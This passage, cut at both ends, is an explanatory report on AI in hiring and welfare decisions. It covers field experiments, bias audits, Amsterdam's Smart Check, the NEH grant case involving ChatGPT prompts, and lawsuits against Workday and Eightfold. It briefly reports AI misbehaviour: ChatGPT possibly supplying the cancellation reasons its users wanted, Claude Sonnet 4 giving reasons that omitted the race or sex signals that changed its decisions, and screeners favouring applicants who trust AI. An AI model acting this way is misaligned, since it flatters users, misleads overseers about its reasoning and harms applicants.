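With so many applicants, these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The gain in the last row came from more people starting work, since about 82% of those who started stayed for a month in both groups. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

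The researchers think the AI collected more useful information. Half of its interviews covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. Speed may also have helped, because the AI could interview people straight away, and applicants in this industry often approach several recruitment companies at once.

The evidence on bias is more limited. In a survey that 14% of invited applicants completed, 3.3% of those who had spoken to the AI said they felt discriminated against because of their sex, compared with 6.0% of those who had spoken to a recruiter. The counts reported beside these figures, 62 of 1,818 people and 22 of 346, give 3.4% and 6.4%. The survey can't show whether women and men had equal chances of an offer. Because people made all the hiring decisions, the experiment tested AI for gathering information about applicants, not for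 judging them.

Jabarian cautions that voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured jobs best, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from his university. He took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended.

### When AI also scores the applicant

In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judgments. In 2024 they advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. Many applicants had to record answers to interview questions with no interviewer present. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool, which may not have been generative, then scored the same 1,019 interviews.

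The AI scored women and under-represented minorities, mainly Black and Hispanic applicants, higher than the recruiters did, and scored men, white applicants and Asian applicants lower. In shortlists based on its scores, the share of women was over 10 percentage points higher and the share of minority applicants was over 7 points higher.

That difference could mean that the recruiters were biased against these groups or that the AI was biased in their favour. To help decide, the researchers looked up applicants' careers on LinkedIn a year later. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good at predicting who had found work and how senior they were. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a good or bad first answer influenced how they marked the rest. These findings favour the AI, but careers also depend on other employers' decisions, which may be biased too. The AI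 could also predict better overall and still score some groups incorrectly.

AI scores can also influence recruiters for the better. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) found that showing evaluators an AI's scores closed a gap in their assessments that had disadvantaged women.

Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, tested a generative system that interviews candidates for 30 to 40 minutes and rates their skills. It belongs to micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the four researchers work. All 1,108 candidates in the first experiment completed the AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the report on them. A hiring manager then interviewed the 140 finalists without knowing which recruiters had chosen them. The manager passed 46% of the finalists whose recruiters had seen the report and 29% of the others. The true difference could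 plausibly be anything from 1 to 34 percentage points. A second experiment, with 70 finalists, found a similar gap, but chance could explain it.

The report seems to help by testing claims that applicants make on their résumés. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who completed the AI interview had listed a required skill that they could not demonstrate at all. An independent developer who did not know the AI's ratings agreed with them in 96% of the cases checked.

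### Applicants who drop out

An AI interview can also change which applicants stay in the hiring process. In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, about 85% of applicants continued when there was no interview, 68% when the interview was live online, and only 40% when they had to record their answers. The recorded interview deterred many of the best-qualified applicants, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete it. An employer could therefore lose some women at the interview stage and then gain others through the AI's scoring.

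About three-quarters of the people micro1 invited to an AI interview never completed it, and women dropped out slightly more often than men. In an online experiment, *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (2026) found that LLM evaluation discouraged applications, especially from women, even when a human was also involved. However, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes two studies in which applicants thought better of an organisation if a manager reviewed the AI's decision to reject them.

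Applicants in the Philippines were much keener on AI interviews. Given the choice, 78% picked the AI, perhaps because they could do the interview immediately. Those who picked the AI had slightly lower test scores than those who picked a recruiter. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* uses data from the same experiment to model what happens when employers treat the choice itself as a sign of ability. In the model, weaker applicants do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random. Offering applicants a human interviewer is therefore safer if the person who makes the hiring decision does not know what they chose.

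### Eightfold's comparison with general LLMs

Eightfold sells hiring software that gives each candidate a Match Score for how well they fit a job. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared the Match Score with nine general LLMs on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. The candidates had declared their sex, race or both. The researchers removed names and contact details from the résumés and counted a candidate as selected if the score was at or above the model's median.

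They then calculated impact ratios, as in the four-fifths rule. The table gives the ratio for the group with the lowest selection rate.

| Model | By sex | By race | By sex and race together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| o3-mini | 0.938 | 0.640 | 0.647 |
| o4-mini | 0.881 | 0.786 | 0.714 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.851 | 0.773 | 0.616 |
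| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 0.907 | 0.667 | 0.666 |
| Llama 4-Maverick | 0.928 | 0.689 | 0.673 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

Match Score was the only model to stay above 0.8 in every column. It was also the best at predicting which candidates had reached an on-site interview, received an offer or been hired.

All four researchers work for Eightfold, which has an interest in showing that its product beats a cheap chatbot, particularly while applicants are suing vendors of hiring software. The company also chose the data, the prompt and the cut-off. Some of the employers may have seen Match Score's ratings when they decided whom to interview, which would make the ratings look more accurate than they were. An outside researcher would need the data to check this.

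The low ratios do not necessarily come from comparing Black and white applicants. GPT-4o selected 65.9% of Black and 68.5% of white candidates, a ratio of 0.96. Its overall ratio of 0.774 compares Native American candidates (59.3%) with Asian ones (76.6%), and the margin of error is wide enough that the true ratio could be above 0.8. Unlike the name audits, the study compared real people with different qualifications, so some of the gaps may reflect those differences.

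Even so, the comparison gives employers a reason to test a general LLM on their own applicants before relying on it.

### When employers share a model

A simple calculation shows how much a shared model reduces a rejected applicant's chances elsewhere. Suppose that ten employers each reject half of a pool of equally good applicants. If they judge independently, the share whom all ten reject is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024,

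or about one in a thousand. If all ten use one model that gives them the same answer, they all reject the same half.

| Independent models among the ten employers | Applicants rejected by all ten | Average acceptances per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 5, each used by two employers | 3.1% | 5 |
| 2, each used by five employers | 25% | 5 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 |

The average stays at five throughout, so an audit of each employer's selection rate would find nothing unusual. Sharing a model also magnifies a small bias against a group. If the group's rejection rate is 55% instead of 50%, about 0.25% of its members are rejected by every employer when employers decide independently, compared with 55% when they share a model.

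Real markets lie between these extremes. Human employers share prejudices, so their decisions are not fully independent, and two employers using the same LLM will have different jobs and prompts. Using models from different developers should help, but less than the table suggests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 LLMs and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would produce agreement a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

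Mistakes on test questions are only a rough guide to mistakes in judging people. The simulated job market described earlier is closer to hiring, but nobody has measured the share of real applicants who are rejected everywhere they apply, because that would require linking their rejections across employers.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare algorithm

Amsterdam tried harder than most public bodies to build a fair system. From 2019 it developed Smart Check, which predicted whether a welfare application needed investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home, and more than half of investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with errors.

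Smart Check combined 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, into a risk score. It was not generative AI, and its method lets people see how much each fact contributed. The facts did not include sex, nationality or age. Amsterdam trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of an investigation by *MIT Technology Review* and two partners.

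One of those partners published the technical analysis, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. It shows that the original model could look biased against either Dutch or non-Dutch applicants, depending on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
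| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the second row, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. But the rows are linked:

share wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of flags that are wrong.

For Dutch applicants, 34.6% × 39.6% is 13.7%. Two groups can have equal values in both the second and fourth rows only if the model flags them at the same rate. If it does, but one group really has more applications with errors, the model must miss more of that group's errors, so choosing a measure means choosing which inequality to accept.

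To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. For people with Western nationalities, it gave more weight to cases that had needed investigation and less to cases that had not. It did the reverse for people with non-Western nationalities. In tests, the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the model's bias against full-time parents.

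The city then ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model in a pilot in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the original bias. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

Part of the reversal may be chance. In an invented example with 800 men and 800 women, wrongly flagging 120 men and 146 women would be a 22% difference, but not a statistically significant one. The excess of investigations probably arose because the model's threshold was too low, since more than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

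Accounts of the Smart Check pilot differ on what people did. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the two could not be compared directly, while Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed the same applications. They may be describing different steps. According to *Researchworthiness*, the official Dutch entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, an enforcement officer checked each application the model flagged.

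The project's staff wanted about another year of testing, but could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said that he would have found an algorithm with such bias very difficult to justify. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy.

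In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and advocates asked the city to stop. They argued that checking everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that better bias tests would not have resolved.

Passing a test on old cases does not guarantee fair results on new ones, and this applies to LLMs too. Amsterdam discovered this with a model that used 15 known inputs and did not change during the pilot. A benefits officer who pastes case files into a chatbot has neither known inputs nor a fixed model, so live monitoring matters even more.

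### Are algorithms easier to examine than people?

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. A recruiter can offer a plausible reason for any rejection and may sincerely believe it. An algorithm's designers must choose what it predicts and which data it learns from, and they can record those choices. An investigator can also change one fact about an applicant and run the algorithm again to see whether the result changes. The researchers add that algorithms could be fairer than people, provided regulators can see the records.

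Amsterdam's experience largely supports the first claim. The city found the original bias before the model had affected anyone, and outsiders could check its work because it shared the code and ran their tests on its data. While testing the model, the city also assessed its caseworkers and found them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Those caseworkers resumed the screening after the pilot, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases.

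But some agencies have not tested their systems for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Commercial secrecy also makes systems harder to examine. Even Aka and colleagues, two of whom work for micro1, describe only the inputs and outputs of its system because the prompts and scoring method are proprietary.

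The claim that algorithms can be fairer has mixed support. The recorded interviews in the United States are the best evidence for it, because the AI's shortlists were more diverse and its scores predicted careers better. Smart Check's pilot is evidence against it, and Eightfold's results need an independent test.

General LLMs are easy to test with paired audits but hard to inspect. Amsterdam could identify the few facts that decided a score in its system, but nobody can do that with a general LLM. To investigate a rejected applicant's complaint, an employer needs to have saved the prompt, the model version and every answer.

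## Court cases over decisions made with AI

Someone who suspects that an AI tool treated them unfairly usually has no right to see the prompt or the answer, but a lawsuit can give them access. In American courts, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath before trial, in a process called discovery. In a case about cancelled humanities grants, discovery revealed the exact question a government official had asked ChatGPT.

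### How two officials cancelled the grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds work in history, literature, philosophy and related fields. In early April 2025, the holders of more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, received cancellation notices. Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven individual grant holders sued. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), federal judge Colleen McMahon reconstructed the events from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

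President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. NEH staff reviewed the grants made under President Biden and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending, then took over. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, managed grants or judged humanities projects.

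Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality", and sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He then looked for more to cancel among the grants that NEH staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each short description from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer yes or no and explain why, all in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither man read the grant applications or looked at the projects' websites.

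Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations into his lists as "DEI Rationales" and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, who did not know that an AI had written the rationales. On 1 April McDonald replied that there was no justification for cancelling a project if its rationale showed no DEI component, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Fox sent the notices from an address outside the NEH, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

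One version of the notice told recipients the NEH was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda. It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, so recipients had no reason to suspect that AI was involved. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, lost $60,000 in funding for a book about a 1962 temple theft. She says the NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job to write it.

### What discovery changed

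The government at first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record of the decision. None mentioned AI or explained how the grants were chosen. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and allowed discovery, and the government produced about 3,700 more documents. Depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath, provided the remaining details.

The emails and testimony from discovery affected the result. In 2025, before discovery, McMahon had found that the grant holders were likely to win their free speech claim but had not shown they were likely to win their claim that DOGE had no authority to cancel grants. On 7 May 2026, she decided both claims in their favour.

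### Authority, free speech and equal protection

McMahon held that DOGE lacked the authority to cancel the grants. Congress had given the NEH's chair the power to award grants, and the chair must normally wait for advice from a council of private citizens. Congress gave DOGE no power over the grants, and the President's orders described its staff as advisers. Because Fox and Cavanaugh had made the decisions themselves, the cancellations had no legal effect. This ground would have applied even if they had read every application.

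On free speech, the government argued that it need not pay for every kind of expression. It relied on cases such as *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court let it withhold family-planning money from programs that offered abortion. McMahon replied that Congress had written that restriction itself, whereas it had done nearly the opposite for the NEH by telling it to support work that reflects the diversity of American culture, including that of minority and tribal communities. She held that a new administration may set its own priorities for future grants within the law, but that cancelling existing grants because of the views officials saw in them was "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination". This applied even to grants that ChatGPT had mislabelled, because what mattered was the officials' reason for cancelling a grant, even if they were mistaken about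 its content. McMahon also found that targeting grants because they dated from the Biden years unlawfully punished political association.

The equal protection ruling bears most directly on biased decisions. The government must pass a very demanding test when it classifies by race, ethnicity, national origin or religion, and a somewhat easier one when it classifies by sex. McMahon found hundreds of instances in which ChatGPT's explanation relied only on a project's connection to a race, a sex or another protected trait. One project was a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, a mass killing of Black Americans after the Civil War. When a lawyer asked Fox why it counted as DEI, he answered, "It's focused on a singular race."

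Two of the grants happen to form a rough paired audit, since both paid for discussions about the experience of war. ChatGPT answered yes for the one about Chinese American veterans and no for the one involving veterans in West Texas, explaining that the second "focuses on veterans". The descriptions differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a proper audit, but McMahon found no difference in merit or waste that could justify treating the two grants differently.

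This third ground may be the easiest to attack on appeal, because the protected traits belonged to the people the projects were about, who were not necessarily the people who lost the grants. For example, a white historian could lose a grant for studying Black history. The government denied that it had classified grants by protected traits, but McMahon said the evidence blatantly contradicted this.

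McMahon ordered the government to rescind the notices and barred it from cancelling the grants again on similar grounds, but she did not order it to pay the money immediately. Her trial court decision does not bind other courts, and a higher court could reverse it. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court rejected an administration appeal over other DEI-related funding cuts, according to the Free Speech Center's *Supreme Court rebuffs Trump administration appeal over DEI funding cuts* (2026). That dispute was about research grants at the University of California, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026), so it did not settle the humanities case.

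### Why using ChatGPT was no defence

The government also suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, decided what to look for and adopted the answers. She compared the excuse to that of a lawyer who files a brief full of invented citations and blames the chatbot. She held that when the government uses an AI's classifications in its official actions, they become the government's own.

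Fox described ChatGPT's answers as an "intermediary step", but he had not reviewed them, and the government could not point to a single grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. He also testified that he had done nothing to ensure that ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI would not discriminate by race.

McDonald reviewed the lists and, when lawyers showed him examples, agreed that some of the rationales made no sense. But he had no power to change the result, so this was not meaningful human review, and McMahon called his name on the notices a "fig leaf".

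Her reasoning concerns the government's constitutional duties, which private employers don't have. Employers would still be unwise to count on blaming a chatbot, since they too choose the tool and act on its answers.

### The tool, the prompt and the purpose

Some of ChatGPT's answers were absurd, and others were fairly reasonable replies to a bad question. The table lists four of the projects ChatGPT labelled as DEI.

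| Project | ChatGPT's reason | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | The industry influenced local officials | Tool |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It celebrates historic architecture and culture | Tool and prompt |
| Digitising African American newspapers from California | It preserves underrepresented voices | Prompt and purpose |
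| The documentary on the Colfax Massacre | The event affected Black civil rights | Purpose |

The plastics answer is plainly wrong, because the reason given has nothing to do with any ordinary meaning of DEI. The prompt made such errors more likely. It used the words "at all" and didn't define DEI, so almost anything about culture or history could qualify. The 120-character limit also left little room to explain a doubtful case.

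McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them. That is possible, but the opinion contains no test of it, and ChatGPT sometimes answered no. A researcher could rerun the same descriptions, once with a definition of DEI and once asking whether each project was mainly about DEI. The number of answers that changed would show how much of the problem came from the wording.

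A better prompt would probably have saved the grants for the plastics history and the Dutch house, but not the one for the Colfax documentary, because the officials wanted to cancel projects like that. A more accurate classifier might even have helped them find more. The officials cancelled 1,057 grants as DEI. They also cancelled roughly 400 without that label as part of clearing out Biden-era grants, and a better prompt would not have protected those either.

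The officials' purpose therefore explains most of what was unlawful. Fox had begun with a keyword search, which would have caught many of the same projects without any AI. ChatGPT made the review faster and broader, flagging grants for cancellation that NEH staff had judged unrelated to DEI. It also wrote a reason for each grant, which made decisions that nobody had thought through look considered.

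### *Mobley v. Workday*

No court has made comparable findings about hiring software. The leading case is against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued in 2023, claiming discrimination by race, age and disability. He alleges that Workday's screening tools unlawfully rejected him for more than 100 jobs, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). His complaint describes one rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests that no person read the application, but it doesn't show whether the software rejected him or why.

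Mobley sued Workday and not the employers, so he first had to show that federal discrimination law covers Workday. That law applies to employers, employment agencies and their agents. Workday argued that it is only a software vendor, and that it screens job-seekers but does not find them for employers, as an agency would (JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review*, 2024). The EEOC sided with Mobley in April 2024, arguing that Workday could count as an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent.

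In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted only the last of these. She found that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. But its customers had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others, which employers traditionally do themselves, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). If a hotel chain paid a recruiter to reject weak applications, the recruiter would be acting as the chain's agent. On Lin's reasoning, a company that supplies software to do the same job can also be an agent.

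She also dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, according to the summary of the order in Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The remaining claims mainly allege disparate impact. Private applicants can still bring such claims even though the federal government has retreated from that doctrine.

Vendor liability could help where each employer makes too few hires to reveal a pattern of bias, because a vendor that serves thousands of employers may hold enough records to detect one. Liability would also give vendors a stronger reason to test their products. But a vendor may have little control over the requirements each customer sets, and could be held liable for a customer's bad criterion.

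The agent theory is harder to apply to a general chatbot. Workday knows what its customers are delegating because it sells a product for handling applicants, but OpenAI knows nothing about the hotel owner's vacancy. The hotel owner would bear most of the responsibility, although the main federal law on job discrimination does not cover businesses with fewer than 15 employees.

### The age claim and the rulings of 2026

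In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which others can choose to join. It covers applicants aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and did not get an employment recommendation. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected about 1.1 billion applications in that period. The number indicates the possible scale but isn't evidence of bias, since most applications for most jobs fail.

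Provisional certification means that the applicants' claims look similar enough that they can be told about the case and invited to join. To win, they would have to show that Workday's recommendations put older people at a disadvantage, and that each employer's own requirements did not cause it. Defendants also have an easier defense under age discrimination law than under the rules on race and sex, because a practice that harms older applicants is lawful if it is based on a reasonable factor other than age.

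On 22 June 2026 Lin granted part of Workday's latest motion to dismiss but let claims under California's employment discrimination law continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she held the link to California sufficient because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there. If that reasoning holds, a vendor's location could matter as much as the applicant's.

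Workday also sought an early appeal on whether the federal age law allows job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have held that it does not, so a win for Workday could end the collective. In July a judge refused because the collective already had provisional certification, discovery was under way and the applicants had filed a new complaint, so an appeal then would not end the case materially sooner (Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026)). Workday can still raise the question after a final judgment.

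Headlines about these rulings are easy to misread because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that everything in the complaint is true and asks whether it would break the law. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, sums up the effect of a March 2026 order in the case as "not much, carry on". No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

### *Kistler v. Eightfold*

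In January 2026, Erin Kistler and another job applicant sued Eightfold, the company whose Match Score was tested against general LLMs. They argue that the score is a consumer report, like a credit report or a background check, and that Eightfold owes applicants the protections that go with one. This claim does not require them to prove that the score is biased.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 applies to companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people and supply it to others for decisions on credit, insurance or employment. An employer that wants such a report must tell the applicant and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must give them a copy and a description of their rights. The person can also see their file and dispute mistakes, which the reporting company must investigate, normally within 30 days. Kistler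 argues that applicants scored by Eightfold received none of these protections.

The case depends heavily on where Eightfold gets its information. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold gathers data about applicants from outside sources, including social media, and uses it to build profiles. That would make it look like a background-check company. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide. If so, it can argue that it only helps employers analyse their own files.

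A right to see the score would help applicants who now don't know that a score exists. It would be most useful for correcting factual errors, such as a missing qualification or another person's work history. Disputing the score itself would be harder, because an applicant can prove that they have a nursing licence, but it is unclear what evidence would show that a three out of five should have been a four. Applicants also couldn't detect a disparity between groups from their own file alone, though they might begin to see one if they compared files.

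### Lawsuits as evidence

Researchers write the prompts for their audits, so the audits show how a model responds to questions an employer might ask. The humanities case recorded what an official actually asked, what he knew about the tool and what he did with the answers. His explanation of the Colfax decision is evidence of motive, which a paired audit could not produce. An audit of ChatGPT alone would also have missed McDonald's email and the fact that his objection changed nothing.

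But lawsuits are a poor guide to how common such practices are, because they begin only when someone suspects a wrong and can find a lawyer. The humanities grant holders had the backing of national associations, and had more than 1,400 near-identical cancellations within three days as evidence. An applicant whom a chatbot has ranked sixth for a receptionist's job has no such backing or evidence. Other agencies may or may not have used similar prompts, and the ruling isn't evidence either way.

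Many cases also settle before the evidence becomes public, and even when a case doesn't settle, the record may have gaps. Some of the plaintiffs in the humanities case asked for sanctions over missing messages on Signal, a private messaging app. McMahon assumed that officials had failed to preserve some messages but denied the request because the plaintiffs had not shown that the loss had harmed their case or that anyone had meant to deprive them of the evidence.

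Courts are also slow. The humanities case took a year to reach judgment, and it was that quick partly because the main facts were beyond dispute. Mobley sued in 2023, and the software he complains about may have changed several times before a court decides whether it was biased.

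## Trials of technical fixes and organisational checks

An employer can try to prevent a biased decision well before it reaches a court. The easiest method to try is adding a sentence to the prompt that asks the model to be fair.

### Telling the model to be fair

Early results were encouraging. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) put 9,450 yes-or-no questions to Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 70 decisions, such as whether to offer someone a job or a loan, the questions differed only in the person's age, race and gender. Without special instructions, Claude tended to favour women over men and people of other races over white people, and to disfavour people over 60.

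The researchers scored these differences on a scale where 0 means equal treatment and 1 would turn a 50% chance of a yes into 73%. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal, or that it should ignore demographic details, lowered the average score to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into about 54%. The new answers had a correlation of about 0.92 with the old ones, so the model's decisions still varied from case to case much as before.

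Those questions were only a paragraph long. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether such instructions still work in a fuller prompt. In simple prompts, four anti-bias instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With the same instructions, the gaps reached 12 percentage points. Mistral Small 24B went from a 2-point gap to an 11-point gap in favour of Black candidates. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

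Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the bias, but deleting that language did not remove it. Having the models reason before answering removed the gap in one setting, though it returned under the top-10% rule. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the signal of race or sex changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. An employer who reads the model's reasons may therefore see nothing wrong. An instruction leaves the name in the prompt, where it can still affect the answer.

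*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure with five models and Japanese résumés. The models scored résumés with women's names 0.16 points higher than those with men's names on a ten-point scale. When told to disregard name and gender, they still favoured women's names by 0.14 points, and chance could explain the change. The researchers tested only one wording of the instruction, so another might work better.

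Fairness instructions can also make a bias worse. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to act as hiring managers. The paper comes from a 2024 thesis, so the models, which include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are old. On average they were 14% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, but most recommended lower pay for women. Adding a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion did not reliably reduce either gap. It made a small hiring gap in GPT-3.5 much clearer, and under one of the fairness prompts a Llama model was up to three times as likely to hire women. A general push in favour of women could not have fixed both gaps, because the hiring gap already favoured women.

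Gerszberg and colleagues also asked the models for reasons, which cut the share of candidates hired by 15% to 40%. An employer who adds that request as a safeguard may end up with a much stricter screener. *Small Changes, Big Impact* tested 18 models and found that asking for reasons slightly widened the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups, though some models improved.

### Removing names and other signals

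Redaction software replaces names and similar details with a placeholder before the model reads the application. In the Japanese experiment, it removed nearly all of the women's advantage. This was inevitable because the man's and the woman's applications differed only in the name. The models still gave the identical redacted prompts different scores 17% of the time, which gives an idea of how noisy any single score is. GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, so employers should check that the screener still works with redaction.

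The harder problem is that résumés can reveal ethnicity and sex even without names. *Small Changes, Big Impact* added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to 100 nameless résumés written for jobs in Singapore. Languages alone revealed ethnicity almost perfectly, while hobbies and activities revealed sex. Résumés with markers of Chinese or white men generally did best, and those with Malay or Indian markers did worst.

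Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave every candidate the same languages and varied only the descriptions of their community work and interests. Nine models still identified the intended background 76% of the time, though the rate ranged from 9% to 69% when the clues were faintest. The background hardly affected the candidates' scores, and any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100.

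A model can therefore recognise a group without treating it differently. The two studies also used different measures. *Small Changes, Big Impact* counted how often a group's résumés tied for the top score, so a candidate could miss out on a place by one point. Chen and Xiao looked at average scores, which a one-point difference barely affects. The first measure matters more to an employer that interviews only the top few candidates.

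Applicants who write their résumés with a chatbot may add clues to their gender that remain after anonymisation. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had several models write German résumés from the same profiles under different names. They removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple classifier could still reliably tell the men's résumés from the women's, because the models had chosen slightly different neutral words. Traces of ethnicity were much weaker.

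Removing every clue to an applicant's race or ethnicity would also remove evidence of their qualifications. Karvonen and Marks found that models reacted to a link with a historically Black college, but few employers would ignore education altogether. Language skills can also suggest ethnicity, but a hotel with Chinese guests needs to know which applicants speak Mandarin.

### Fixed criteria and shuffled lists

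An employer can list the job's requirements and have the model mark each one as present, absent or unclear in each application, instead of asking it for "the best five". A written rule then turns the marks into a shortlist. This lets a person check each of the model's judgments against the application.

A safeguard that relies on a model's marks works only if those marks are right. *Can AI Judge You?*, a November 2026 audit of whether models are ready for use in hiring, tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. Experts had reviewed the job requirements, and the researchers added or removed particular qualifications. All four models reliably detected an added qualification. When three essential qualifications were missing, the detection rate ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

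An overall verdict can hide such failures. After the researchers removed three essential qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72 to 59.5 out of 100, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. Scores out of 100 were the most sensitive to changes in qualifications, but the pass mark that best matched a model's yes-or-no decisions varied between models, from 53 to 73. An employer that changes models therefore needs to reset the pass mark.

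Changing the scoring method can also overcorrect for bias. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) describes screeners that favoured applicants who expressed trust in AI. Its most effective prompt-level fix reduced the bias, but some settings were unstable and overcorrected.

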